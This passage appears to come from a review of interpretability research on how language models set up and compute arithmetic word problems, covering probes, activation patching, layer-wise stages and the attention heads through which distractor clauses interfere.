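**Does the state contain more than copies of the digits?** Suppose the state contains only separate codes for the two digits. A linear probe can then only give each digit a score and add the scores, which isn't enough for many targets. For example, a probe for whether a + b is divisible by 5 should output "yes" for 1 + 4 and 4 + 1, and "no" for 1 + 1 and 4 + 4. But the two "yes" totals are made up of the same four scores as the two "no" totals, so the "yes" totals can't both be above the threshold while the "no" totals are both below it. Merin measures how well a probe can do from the bare digits, calls this the copy ceiling, and counts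 only accuracy above it. Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the digits in some way.

The choice of target matters, which is why Merin uses last digits and remainders. A probe with clean copies of all six digits in 327 + 471 could add them up after weighting them by 100, 10 and 1, so the copy ceiling for the first digit of the sum would be high. Sun's team has to rely on the sum becoming readable later than the numbers. In the kiwi problem, the copy ceiling test could be applied to Friday plus Saturday, but not to Sunday's 88, because that number depends only on Friday's and a probe can work out any function of a single number from a copy of it.

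**Does it follow the operation?** A model might mix two digits in a way that makes a + b and a − b equally readable, without having calculated either. Merin therefore writes twin problems in which someone either gives Maya stickers or takes some away. After removing what copies of the inputs can explain, the analysis measures how much of the remaining variation in the states a + b explains and how much a − b explains. D₊ is the lead of a + b on the addition problems, D₋ is the lead of a − b on the subtraction problems, and

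I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the states represent sums more strongly than differences whichever operation the problem requires, that bias raises D₊ and lowers D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out in their average, I. In Ouro-1.4B, a + b explained 0.006 of the remaining variation on addition problems and a − b explained 0.004. On subtraction problems the figures were 0.001 and 0.008. D₊ is therefore 0.002, D₋ is 0.007 and I is 0.0045. Merin divides I by N, the average share that the required operation explains, here 0.007. The ratio is 0.64 from these rounded figures and 0.63 from the exact ones.

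A ratio above zero could still arise by chance from a complicated mixture of the inputs. To see how large such a ratio can get, Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that contain copies of the inputs and one generic mixture of them, but not a + b. The highest ratio was 0.19, and the pass mark is one and a half times that, rounded up to 0.30. None of 420 fresh sets reached the pass mark. Merin also ranks the candidate against other combinations of the inputs, but this ranking doesn't affect the verdict.

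**Is it used?** The last test is a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a state. Let the columns of U be the directions along which states with different values of the candidate differ. The researcher takes the state h′ from a partner problem with another value and sets

h → h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

This operation, which Merin calls a clamp, gives h the partner's value along those directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The comparison cases are a clamp on random directions, which should do nothing, and a patch of the whole state, which shows whether the position matters. The value counts as used if the clamp changes the output to what the partner's value implies in a larger share of pairs than the random clamp does, by at least 10 percentage points. It counts as unused if the difference is reliably below 2 points. Anything in between is unclear.

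The clamp has to leave out directions that also carry copies of the inputs. In a short version of Kudo's task, clamping the directions for b near the end of the question made the model write the partner's b in 30% of pairs. When Merin excluded the directions for the copied digit from the clamp, the rate fell to 2%, so most of the apparent effect of b had come from one of the numbers used to calculate it.

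### Trying the tests on known cases

A protocol this strict might reject everything, so Merin tried it on two easy cases where the answer was already clear, because b was either the next token or already written. When Qwen2.5-7B is one token away from writing b, clamping b makes it write the partner's value in 61% of pairs, and a random clamp never does. Clamping at the written digit b, which the model reads four tokens later to calculate a, changes a in 81% of pairs.

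The first version of the operation test failed on one of them. It compared how accurately probes could read a + b and a − b, but one token before b, the state encodes the pair of digits so clearly that probes could read even arbitrary functions of them with at least 0.99 accuracy, so the correct operation could not stand out. Merin then switched to shares of variation, set the pass mark, and tested the new version on fresh cases in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where it succeeded.

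A harder case involves a value that the model never writes. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The unwritten value is the country, which the model has to identify to find the capital. Clamping the country at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, close to the 85% for replacing the whole state.

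A simple classifier (a probe) also identified the country from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on. But replacing the entire state at that token, in any of the layers tested up to layer 20, had practically no effect on the answer. The state there encodes the country, but the model does not use it. A researcher with only a probe would probably have concluded that the model stores the country at this token for use in the answer, since the token comes right before it.

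In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found something similar in a small model that passes through six hidden "thought" steps instead of writing its reasoning. In one task, the model multiplies two numbers, adds 1, multiplies the result by a third number and adds 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. The intermediate result was readable at all six steps. But when the researchers corrupted the second number and then restored the correct state at one position at a time, they recovered the right answer only at the start of the thought phase and at the first two steps. Another test, in which the answer token could attend to only one step, suggested that the third and fourth steps also matter. Neither test showed that the model uses the copies in the last two steps.

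On longer problems, only the last one or two intermediate results stayed readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to multiplication, which often discards information about earlier steps. Modulo 50, for example, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30, so the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on which it was. A model can therefore reach the answer without a record of every step. Modulo a prime number such as 41, multiplying different remainders by the same nonzero number always gives different results. In that case, the readable intermediate results largely disappeared, and accuracy fell sharply.

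Merin also trained five small models on problems in which the unwritten value matters eight tokens after it forms. In all five, the clamp detected the value at the correct position and nowhere else. The operation test gave a positive result at every position, including filler tokens where the value was readable but had no effect. It also gave a false positive on one of 270 new sets of artificial states that contained no such value. A pass on the operation test is therefore evidence that the value is present in computed form, but only the clamp shows that the model uses it.

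### Two cases that remain open

In the first case, Ouro-1.4B directly answers problems of the form a + b − c, for example when Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. Just before the last digit of the answer, a + b passes the first three tests, with a ratio of 0.63, although it accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation in the state. But a + b also equals the answer plus c. In the example, the last digits of 47 and 13 add up to 10, which gives the 0 of 60. The model could have calculated 60 and then subtracted 13, or it could have reached 47 by some other route while keeping a copy of the 13. No probe can tell these two possibilities apart, because the last digit of a + b and the last digit of the answer plus c are the same function of the inputs.

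Clamping a + b doesn't settle whether the model computed it as an intermediate quantity. The clamp changes the digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions of the answer itself. Merin also looked at the end of the sentence that gives b and found no clear running total. The model has not yet read c at that point, so it could not have obtained a + b by adding c back to the answer.

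The second case is Kudo's claim. When Qwen2.5-7B writes a chain, the inputs are mixed beyond the copy ceiling before the chain begins, but the operation test gives no clear result. In Kudo's format, the chain restates the equation for b. In a check on 40 pairs, replacing the whole state at either of two positions before the chain never changed the b that the model wrote. It remains unknown whether the model already holds b before the chain begins.

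For direct answers, the table shows the best accuracy of a probe or simple classifier at several positions in Qwen2.5-7B, and how often replacing the whole state there makes the model give the partner's answer.

| Task | Position | Value | Readable with accuracy of | Answer changes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City to capital | Last token of the city's name | Country | 0.96 | 85% of pairs |
| City to capital | Last token of the prompt | Country | 1.00 | 0% |
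| Two-step arithmetic | End of the equation for b | b | 0.63 | 86% |
| Two-step arithmetic | Last token of the prompt | b | 0.58 | 0% |
| Two-step arithmetic | Token just before the answer | b | 0.74 | 85% |

The probe reads b almost equally well at the end of its equation and at the end of the prompt, but only the first of these positions affects the answer. Even there, most of the effect comes from the digit d₂, the token at that position. Clamping this copied digit alone changes the answer in 83% of pairs.

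To test whether the model carries b forward as a separate number, Merin paired problems that had the same answer but different intermediate values, such as a = 2 + b with b = 3 + 1, and a = 0 + b with b = 3 + 3. Both answers are 6. If the first problem received the second one's b, the model should answer 2 + 6 = 8, which is not the answer to either problem. Merin replaced the whole state in every layer at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at the digit that differed between the two equations for b produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

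This experiment would miss a model that carries forward the finished answer, because both problems have the same answer. With pairs that share k but have different answers, the same patch made the model give the partner's answer in 8% of cases, which is between the thresholds for "unused" and "used". Most of that effect came from the equals sign directly before the answer. Kudo's conclusion therefore holds up for b carried on its own, but a weak early form of the answer may still be present. The retest covers only one of Kudo's nine models, and only single-digit problems.

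In these direct answers, the model keeps reading the original digits until about layer 23 of 28 and only then assembles the result. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in mental arithmetic more generally, where the meaningful calculation happens in late layers and only at the last token. Merin's tests can't distinguish whether such a model calculates b and a in quick succession at that point or has learned which answer goes with each combination of k, d₁ and d₂. If it has learned the answers, a wrong direct answer involves no faulty sub-answer to find, and the error lies in how the model maps the inputs as a whole to the answer.

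## Can setting up a problem be separated from carrying it out?

A wrong answer can come from a bad plan or from a good plan badly carried out. The simplest way to tell these apart is to have the model either set up a calculation without doing it or do a calculation that someone else has set up.

### Half the job at a time

Cheng and colleagues wrote four versions of each GSM8K problem. In one problem, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour.

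| Version | What the model receives | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The word problem | 10 |
| Calculation only | 12 × (50/60) | 10 |
| Set-up with numbers | The word problem | 12 × (50/60) |
| Set-up with letters | The word problem with $x an hour and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

The team tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without chain of thought, the models made fewer mistakes setting up problems than calculating results. Chain of thought raised accuracy on the calculation-only version by 58.7 percentage points, averaged over four of the models. It raised set-up accuracy by 17.6 points with numbers and by only 6.7 points with letters. Cheng and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is the main bottleneck when these models answer directly, and that chain of thought helps mostly with arithmetic.

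Set-up was still far from perfect. Without written reasoning, Llama-3 8B found the right formula, with letters in place of numbers, for 45.7% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-32B did so for 76.8%. Calculation was no longer the bottleneck on SVAMP, a collection of one-step word problems, where even the smallest models often did better on calculation than on set-up. In one SVAMP problem, Paco has 26 salty and 17 sweet cookies and eats 14 sweet and 9 salty ones, and the question is how many salty cookies are left. The model has to pick the right two of the four numbers, after which the calculation, 26 − 9, is easy.

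The version with letters also measures more than set-up. Chain of thought raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on the original problems by 64.8 points, so the model must have solved at least 64.8% of them. On the version with letters, it found the right formula for only 56.7%, even with chain of thought, so it solved some problems for which it couldn't write the formula. Combining up to eight steps into one expression is a separate task, and the model may also have seen some of the original problems in training.

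Cheng and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors may also explain much of the accuracy that models lose on perturbed problems, including those of Mirzadeh's team. That may be true when models answer directly, but the models in Mirzadeh's experiments wrote out their reasoning, and the one model whose equations the team checked got nearly all of them right.

When models can write out their reasoning, set-up can become the larger problem, especially if the text hides the mathematics. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, turned competition problems into stories. In one, "25 indicator lights" became a number of lights that form exactly 300 different pairs. The team used GPT-5 to sort the errors that three reasoning models made on stories whose plain versions the models had solved. About 80% of these failures involved an incorrect set-up. DeepSeek R1, for example,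 missed that a gear limited to six rotations a minute needs at least ten seconds per rotation. In a separate classification of mathematical reasoning errors, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 23.2% to arithmetic and algebra.

Cao and colleagues also had models write down the bare mathematical problem behind each story. GPT-5 did so correctly for 81.4% of all stories and 85.6% of the stories it solved. The team takes the second figure as evidence that success depends on a correct set-up. But it is only 4.2 points higher than the first, and the team's averages imply that GPT-5 also solved roughly 60% of the stories it set up incorrectly. The set-up and the solution came from separate replies, so an error in one needn't occur in the other.

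In another experiment, one copy of a model wrote down the bare problem and another copy solved it. Qwen3-14B scored 56.2% this way, compared with 57.7% when it solved the stories directly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 48.9%. So these models can work in two separate stages, but they lose some accuracy.

### Supplying the plan

If the prompt already contains every step, a model can no longer fail by choosing the wrong operations. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open-weight models procedures like this one:

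S₁ = x, S₂ = y
S₃ = S₁ + S₂
S₄ = S₃ − S₂
S₅ = S₄ / S₂
S₆ = S₅ × S₃
S₇ = S₆ − S₄

With x = 6 and y = 3, the result is 12. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It also fell by 24 points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

Faulty arithmetic accounts for only part of this. The share of replies containing a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, and models often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure required. The size of the numbers also matters, since repeated multiplication can produce results with more than 190 digits. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 points higher than on multiplication and division.

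The averages also combine very different results across models and tasks. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 63% accuracy over 5 steps would mean about 91% per step. Fewer than 2 in 10,000 procedures with 95 steps would then be correct, far below the observed 20%. Some combinations of model and operation probably fail within the first few steps, while others stay accurate over many.

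Stronger models can follow a supplied plan for much longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. On each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

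Models without a reasoning mode also made more mistakes in later turns when the team planted wrong totals in the record of earlier ones, even though the plan and the dictionary stayed the same. An execution failure can therefore depend on what the model has already written as well as on how difficult the next step is.

The balance between planning and calculation errors also changes with the puzzle. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tests a model on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model often made calculation errors with both three and four numbers, but it made planning errors much more often with four.

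### Scoring misreading separately

The experiments so far mostly treat reading the problem as part of setting it up. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) measures reading separately, using factual questions instead of mathematics. In one call, a model chooses which of two similar tasks a question poses, such as naming a particular thing or naming its category, or chooses "none of these". It answers the question in another call, which doesn't show those options.

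In 56.4% of 33,145 question-model pairs, the model read the question correctly but answered it wrong. In another 1.4%, it misread the question but gave an accepted answer, which happened in 32% of all misreadings. A test that scored only answers would count these accepted answers as successes.

However, the results don't show that the misreadings caused the wrong answers. If a model misread a question the same way in both calls, it should get misread questions wrong much more often. But on five of the six datasets, the failure rates after a misreading and after a correct reading differed by at most five points. The multiple-choice test also adds errors. Nemotron-3 Nano had the most misreadings, and much of its excess came from choosing whichever option was last.

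All these experiments show what a model can do when a researcher separates setting up a problem from carrying it out. Finding out whether the model also separates the two when it solves a whole problem requires looking at its internal states.

### From 5 + 3 to 5 − 3

When a model answers immediately, it has to set up the problem and calculate the answer in a single pass through its layers. Cheng and colleagues examined this in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, using one-step problems with numbers no larger than 50. They measured the model's internal states at the last token of the prompt.

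Around layers 13 and 14, attention heads start bringing information about the operation to this position, which shows up as higher scores for tokens such as "+" and "add". The numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and MLP layers compute the result from layer 18 onward. Patching between problems that differ only in the operation, or only in the numbers, showed the same order.

The team then patched between problems that differ in both operation and numbers. The source problem calls for 5 + 3 = 8 and the target for 11 − 7 = 4. Copying the last token's state at layer 14 raised the probability of 18 (11 + 7) the most, because the copied state carried addition but not the source's numbers. From layer 15 on, the copied state also carried 5 and 3, so 18 lost probability and 8 gained it.

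In one version, the source problem contains only letters and requires x − y, while the target requires 5 + 3. Copying the model's middle-layer state from the source run into the target run made the model favour 2, the result of 5 − 3. The source run could not have supplied the 2, because it contained no numbers and its next token would have been "x", so the model must have combined the subtraction from one problem with the numbers from the other. Copying the state worked almost as well when the two problems had unrelated stories, and it also worked with multiplication and division.

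These results are good evidence that the model represents the operation in a form it can apply to different numbers. They hold for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B too, in later layers. But these problems require planning only one operation, and Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the problems that required two. The experiments also don't separate understanding the story from choosing the operation. A model could turn "eats" directly into subtraction without representing that there is now less food.

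Problems in which a familiar keyword suggests the wrong operation would help to separate setting up a problem from carrying it out. One of the team's templates comes close to this, with a computer that has x gigabytes free and someone who saves y gigabytes of photos. The free space shrinks, although "saves" might suggest an increase. The published list of examples labels this template as addition.

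### Four stages in a larger model

Qu and Gomes studied longer problems in Llama-3.3-70B and divided solving them into four stages. In the kiwi problem, *schema abstraction* would remove Oliver and the fruit and leave three amounts, the third double the first. *Operation planning* would produce a + b + 2a, *operand binding* would insert 44 and 58, and *computation* would give 190.

To find where one stage ends and the next begins, the researchers took problems that the model solved without written reasoning and saved its state just before the answer. At each layer, they compared pairs of these states by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In some pairs, the two problems shared a template and differed only in details such as names and numbers, while in others they came from different templates.

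At layers 22 and 36, states from different templates became less similar, while states from the same template stayed equally similar. The model was apparently distinguishing kinds of problem but not yet the numbers in each problem. At layer 40, states from the same template also became less similar. The last change came at layer 80, the end of the network.

Probes helped identify what had changed. Before layer 22, a probe could tell with 78% accuracy whether a name or object from the story had appeared in the problem. At layer 22 this fell to 53%, close to guessing, while information about the operations became easier to read. The problem's numbers became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy. Probes could not read the final answer at that layer, but by layer 80 they identified it with 93% accuracy.

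| Stage | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Qwen-2.5-14B (48 layers) | Evidence for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | 11 | 23 | Similarity, probes |
| Operation planning | 36 | 27 | 31 | Similarity, patching |
| Operand binding | 40 | 32 | 37 | Similarity, probes, patching |
| Computation | 80 | 42 | 48 | Similarity, probes |

Each layer number in the table marks the end of a stage. Cheng's team had also studied Qwen2.5 14B, using much simpler problems and different measurements. They found the operation at layers 29 to 32 and the start of the calculation at layer 36, which fits these boundaries well.

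Operation planning has no probe result because there is no single correct plan to probe for. A model could solve the kiwi problem as a + b + 2a or as 3a + b, and both give 190. The similarity measurements show a change at layer 36 but don't identify what changes. Interpreting this stage as planning therefore depends on patching.

A patching experiment described earlier showed that most of what distinguishes a padded problem from one with an extra step reaches the final position between layers 22 and 36. In a second experiment on such pairs, both prompts ended with the same written solution, which was complete for the padded problem but lacked the extra step that the other problem required. Qu and Gomes copied only the state at the solution's last token and measured whether the model would then go straight to its final answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

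They interpret this as the transfer of a plan with no steps left, but a simpler signal to stop writing would produce the same result. The model has to compare the solution with the question to know when to stop, so the experiment shows that information about missing steps reaches this position by layer 36, but not that the state contains the whole sequence of operations.

The evidence for operand binding is more direct. Here the two prompts come from the same template and need the same operations on different numbers. Copying the question's states had an effect of 0.62 at layer 39 but only 0.26 at layer 40. Between the same layers, the effect of patching the final position rose from 0.12 to 0.48, and attention heads supplied much of the change.

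Qu and Gomes also switched off 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36, selected by their response to distractor clauses. Accuracy on problems the model normally solved fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 random heads from other layers. Two annotators then read 60 failed solutions from each condition without knowing which heads were off. They agreed on a planning failure in 91% of the solutions produced with the selected heads off and 10% of those produced with random heads off.

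In one of these problems, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles across, so the answer is 5,572 minutes. With the random heads turned off, the model chose the right operations but answered 5,570. With the selected heads turned off, it correctly worked out the time per mile, then gave 398 minutes as the time for the whole city.

This is evidence that these heads help choose operations. But the comparison heads all came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the experiment doesn't show whether turning off other heads within that range would have a similar effect. The selected heads were also off while the model wrote the entire solution, and a model can lose track of its next step for reasons other than a faulty initial plan.

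### Do the stages match the kinds of failure?

Operand binding and computation correspond fairly well to execution. Qu and Gomes could change a problem's numbers while keeping its operations, and Cheng's team could transplant an operation without its numbers. Both experiments suggest that the operation and the numbers reach the answer position separately, with the operation first. The model could therefore choose the right operation and still make an error when inserting the numbers.

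The boundary between schema abstraction and operation planning is much less clear. In Qu and Gomes's definition, the schema doesn't contain the operations. Yet on SVAMP, a probe could already identify the operation with 90% accuracy at layer 22, where schema abstraction ends. In a one-step problem, the operation is nearly the whole plan, so much of the planning may be complete before the planning stage begins.

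The disappearance of names at layer 22 also does not show that the model has recognised the problem correctly. The model's internal state could lose "Oliver" and "kiwis" and still represent the wrong relation between Friday and Sunday.

The planning experiments have a related difficulty. Their prompts differ in a clause that adds an operation, but this clause also adds an event to the story. If Oliver gives half of his kiwis to a neighbour, the model has to represent the gift as well as plan a division. A patch that transfers the effect of this clause could transfer either the representation of the gift or the plan to divide, even if the two prompts are the same length.

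The apparent order also depends on the choice of token position. The measurements show when each piece of information reaches the token just before the answer, which may be later than when the model first worked it out.

Qu and Gomes repeated the probes at two other positions. Before the model had written any reasoning, names became harder to read at layer 22, but only from 78% to 68%. They became easier to read again at layer 40, presumably because the model was about to use them in its solution. The signals for the problem's numbers and its final answer were almost absent. After a written solution, the answer was readable much earlier because the solution already contained it. Only the change at layer 22 appeared at all three positions.

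A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore insert numbers and calculate again at each written step, rather than going through the four stages only once before it answers. The clearest evidence for the full sequence comes from direct answers, and Llama-3.3-70B gets only about a quarter of the problems right when it answers directly.

An experiment on sums without a story suggests that part of the timing is a general feature of the model. Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sums such as A + B + C. In the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many sums of the same form, so that the token received no information about the other tokens' numbers. They then let only the last token read from the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. The model kept 99.5% of its correct answers.

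Cheng's team had found that numbers arrive at the same two layers in word problems. Their arrival there can't depend on the model first understanding a story, since the bare sums have none. The averaging leaves the operation unchanged, so this experiment is consistent with the model processing the operation early but can't show when it does. The result also doesn't extend to every calculation. For A − B + C, which this model usually gets wrong, only 31% of its correct answers stayed correct.

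Some stages depend less on the dataset than others. On SVAMP, the probes found the same four changes at the same layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Qu and Gomes also tried questions about family relations in fictional biographies, where each step finds a person instead of a number. Words for relations were readable by layer 22, and information about which people belonged to the chain began to appear at layer 39. But these questions had no irrelevant story to remove, and inserting values and finding the result seemed to merge into one process.

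It is also unclear how much a model plans before it starts to write. The small model that Ye's team trained on synthetic problems had identified nearly all the necessary quantities in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds much less foresight on tasks such as checking whether a count is odd or even, where the exact final answer became readable only about one step before the reasoning ended. These results are compatible, because a model can identify which steps to take before it computes their result.

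A better test of planning would keep the story the same and change only the question. The question would have to come after the story, so that it couldn't affect the model's states while it reads the story. After the account of Oliver's three days, one prompt could ask how many kiwis he picked on Sunday and the other how many he picked in total. The first answer requires only 2 × 44 = 88, while the second also requires adding 44 and 58. If the model's states differed only after the question, patching could show where the model turns the same story into two different plans.

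## Where does an irrelevant clause enter the computation?

The remark about small kiwis requires no arithmetic, yet some models subtract five because of it. For that to happen, attention heads must carry information from the clause to the later positions where the model produces its solution. Researchers can look for the layers and heads that carry this information, and for where the clause first appears in the written reasoning.

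Qu and Gomes did this in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. On problems without a distractor, information about the required operations reaches the answer position between layers 22 and 36. They conclude that a distractor clause corrupts the choice of operations in these same layers, but their patching experiment supports only part of that conclusion.

### Replacing the distractor with a neutral clause

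The experiment uses 346 pairs of prompts from 25 story templates. Both prompts in a pair tell the same story, but one contains a distractor clause and the other a neutral filler clause that includes the same number. The model solves the version with the filler and fails on the one with the distractor.

The researchers save the states at all question tokens in the filler run and copy them into the distractor run at a single layer. The model then writes out a solution, and the researchers measure the probability of the right answer at the end.

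Replacing the question's states at layers up to 22 fully restored the right answer's log-probability, an effect of 1.00. By layer 36 the effect had fallen to 0.10, so patching there was too late to help much. When the model answered at once, the effect of patching only the answer position rose from near zero at layer 22 to 0.52 at layer 36. Most of the change came from attention heads.

Qu and Gomes argue that a misreading of the story would have appeared by layer 22 and a mix-up of numbers at layer 40, so they attribute the error to the planning stage in between. The evidence against a mix-up of numbers is reasonable. The distractor has done nearly all its damage by layer 36, and the model is still reading the problem's numbers from the question after that layer. The drop also falls between layers 22 and 36 when the patch uses filler without digits, which removes the distractor's number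 as well.

The evidence against a misreading is much weaker. As in the worked example earlier, copying in harmless states at layer 10 or 20 would restore the right answer even if the clause's own states were already wrong by layer 8. The curve shows only when later positions read the clause. Qu and Gomes don't report a comparison with a clause that does remove something, such as the one about rotten kiwis, which could help distinguish a misreading from a bad plan.

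The same experiment gave similar curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. In both models, the effect fell in the layers where Qu and Gomes had placed operation planning, so the timing is not unique to Llama.

### Scoring heads where the distractor first appears

A model that writes out its reasoning may go several steps before using the distractor. Qu and Gomes therefore looked for the point where a failing solution first uses it. They searched each solution for a number that occurs only in the distractor clause and examined the position just before the sentence containing that number.

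Suppose the model has correctly worked out that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday and continues, "But five of them were smaller, so 88 − 5 = 83." The target token is "But". For every attention head, the researchers calculated how much it raises or lowers the score of "But" through what it reads from the distractor clause:

score of a head = sum over the clause's tokens of (attention to the token) × (push towards the target per unit of attention)

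If a head attends to the clause's word "five" with a weight of 0.3, and the information it takes from that word raises the logit of "But" by 0.02 per unit of attention, the word contributes 0.006 to the head's score. Another head may attend to the same word and lower the logit of "But", which gives that head a negative score.

The researchers averaged these scores over 720 failed solutions and kept the heads in layers 23 to 36 whose score was above 0.0001 or below −0.0001. In 163 heads, reading the clause favoured the sentence that takes up the distractor, and in 134 it worked against that sentence. In a scan of all 80 layers, the share of such heads was highest in this band, at 27.2%, compared with 5.5% in earlier layers and 12.9% in later ones. The band is therefore a sensible place to look, although some heads outside it also respond to the clause.

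The choice of target token is a weakness of this method, because "But" could also open the sentence "But size doesn't matter, so all five count." Most of the target sentences probably do misuse the number, since the researchers used only failed solutions. Still, the score measures a push towards the word "But", not towards subtraction. The threshold is also very low, since a change of 0.0001 in a logit alters the odds of a token by about 0.01%. The scores are best used to choose heads for an intervention.

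### Doubling the heads and switching them off

Qu and Gomes then doubled the output of the selected heads while the model read the problem and wrote its solution. If the 134 opposing heads reduce the distractor's effect but are too weak, doubling their output should let the model solve some problems it had failed. They also switched heads off on problems that the model normally solves and that contain no distractor.

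| Intervention | Heads | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: failures that become correct | Against the distractor sentence | 51% | 31% | 26% |
| | For the distractor sentence | 33% | 37% | 24% |
| | Random | 19% | 22% | 21% |
| Switched off: solved problems still correct | Against the distractor sentence | 47% | 27% | 0% |
| | For the distractor sentence | 6% | 0% | 23% |
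| | Random | 98% | 82% | 91% |

The doubling test uses only problems that the model initially got wrong, so any disturbance can only raise the score. This is probably why doubling random heads fixes about a fifth of the failures. In Llama, doubling the opposing heads fixed 51%, well above that baseline. Llama fails on 22% of the distractor problems, so fixing 51% of those failures would raise its accuracy from 78% to about 89%, provided that doubling the heads didn't make any correct answers wrong.

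Doubling the heads that favour the distractor sentence also fixed 33% of Llama's failures, and in Gemma it worked better than doubling the opposing heads. These results fit less well with a simple contest between the two groups, in which doubling the heads that favour the distractor should have caused more failures. Qu and Gomes point out that the score covers only what a head reads directly from the clause, while doubling strengthens everything the head does throughout the solution. These heads may therefore help the model choose operations in general, and strengthening either group may make the model more likely to choose the right plan.

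The results of switching heads off support this broader role. The two groups together make up the 297 heads whose removal cut Llama's accuracy to 2%, mostly through errors that annotators labelled as planning failures. But the problems in that test contained no distractor. If a problem did contain one, the same heads could fail because they received a faulty representation of the clause, and a recognition failure would then have caused the planning error.

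The random heads in the doubling test again came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the results don't show that the scoring method found the right heads within those layers. In Qwen, the margin over random heads is only three to five points, which is smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates. The evidence for a specific set of heads that resist distractors therefore comes mainly from Llama.

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens a factual answer

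A clause in a word problem can suggest a wrong operation, but even a sentence unrelated to the question can interfere with the model's answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens by putting such sentences before simple factual prompts. For example, adding "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, while "The capital of France is Paris." raises it by 1.8.

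The right answer can lose probability because other words' logits rise while its own stays the same, or because its own logit falls. The second is harder to explain, because the sentence about computers doesn't suggest another capital.

The team examined five models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. After they added an irrelevant sentence, information associated with Germany was still present at the word "Germany". Certain middle-layer heads, which attend to text that fits the question, also put much less attention on the added sentence than they would on an answer. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a stated answer.

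To find where the support for "Berlin" went, the researchers gave each attention head an "intrusion score". The score is the head's attention to the irrelevant text multiplied by the fall in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, both measured at the last position of the prompt. The heads with the highest scores are the *intrusion heads*. By construction, these heads support the right answer less when the irrelevant text is present, at least on the prompts used to select them, so the finding is about the source of that loss rather than its existence.

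A head's output is the sum of what it reads from different positions, so the team could measure the contributions from the irrelevant text and the question separately. In GPT-2 XL, the direct support that a set of twenty heads gave to the right answer fell by 2.95. Only 0.04 of this drop came from the irrelevant text. The heads' contribution from the relation words (such as "capital") fell by 1.41, from the subject by 1.08 and from the final position by 0.37.

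Irrelevant text may affect the computation by drawing attention away from the question, since attention weights always add up to 1. In GPT-2 XL, the share of attention on the irrelevant text rose by 0.25, while the share on the relation words fell by 0.09 and the share on the start-of-text marker fell by 0.11. This can't be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant text comes before the question and can also change the states at the question's own tokens.

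The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of heads lost only 0.06 in direct support. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant sentence with neutral filler of the same length, the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably. In those cases, the presence of extra text in the prompt may matter more than its content.

Other interventions suggest that much of the damage is indirect. The team replaced the output of all attention heads in the middle third of the network, at the final position, with their output from a run without the added sentence. In four of the five models, this reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the right answer's logit. Only blocking the same heads' attention from that position to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17. Qwen2.5-7B didn't follow this pattern, and a short irrelevant sentence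 increased its support for the right answer.

In these experiments the irrelevant text came before the question, whereas a distractor clause usually sits inside a problem. The team found the same pattern when they repeated the main measurements with the text after the question or in the middle of it, so the text's position probably doesn't cause the effect.

### What masking ten heads can repair

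The researchers also tested a more selective repair, in which they blocked about ten intrusion heads, or 1% of a model's heads, from attending to the added text. They left out heads that are important for finding an answer stated in the text. Blocking part of a head's attention strengthens the rest. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the blocked tokens, its other attention weights each grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

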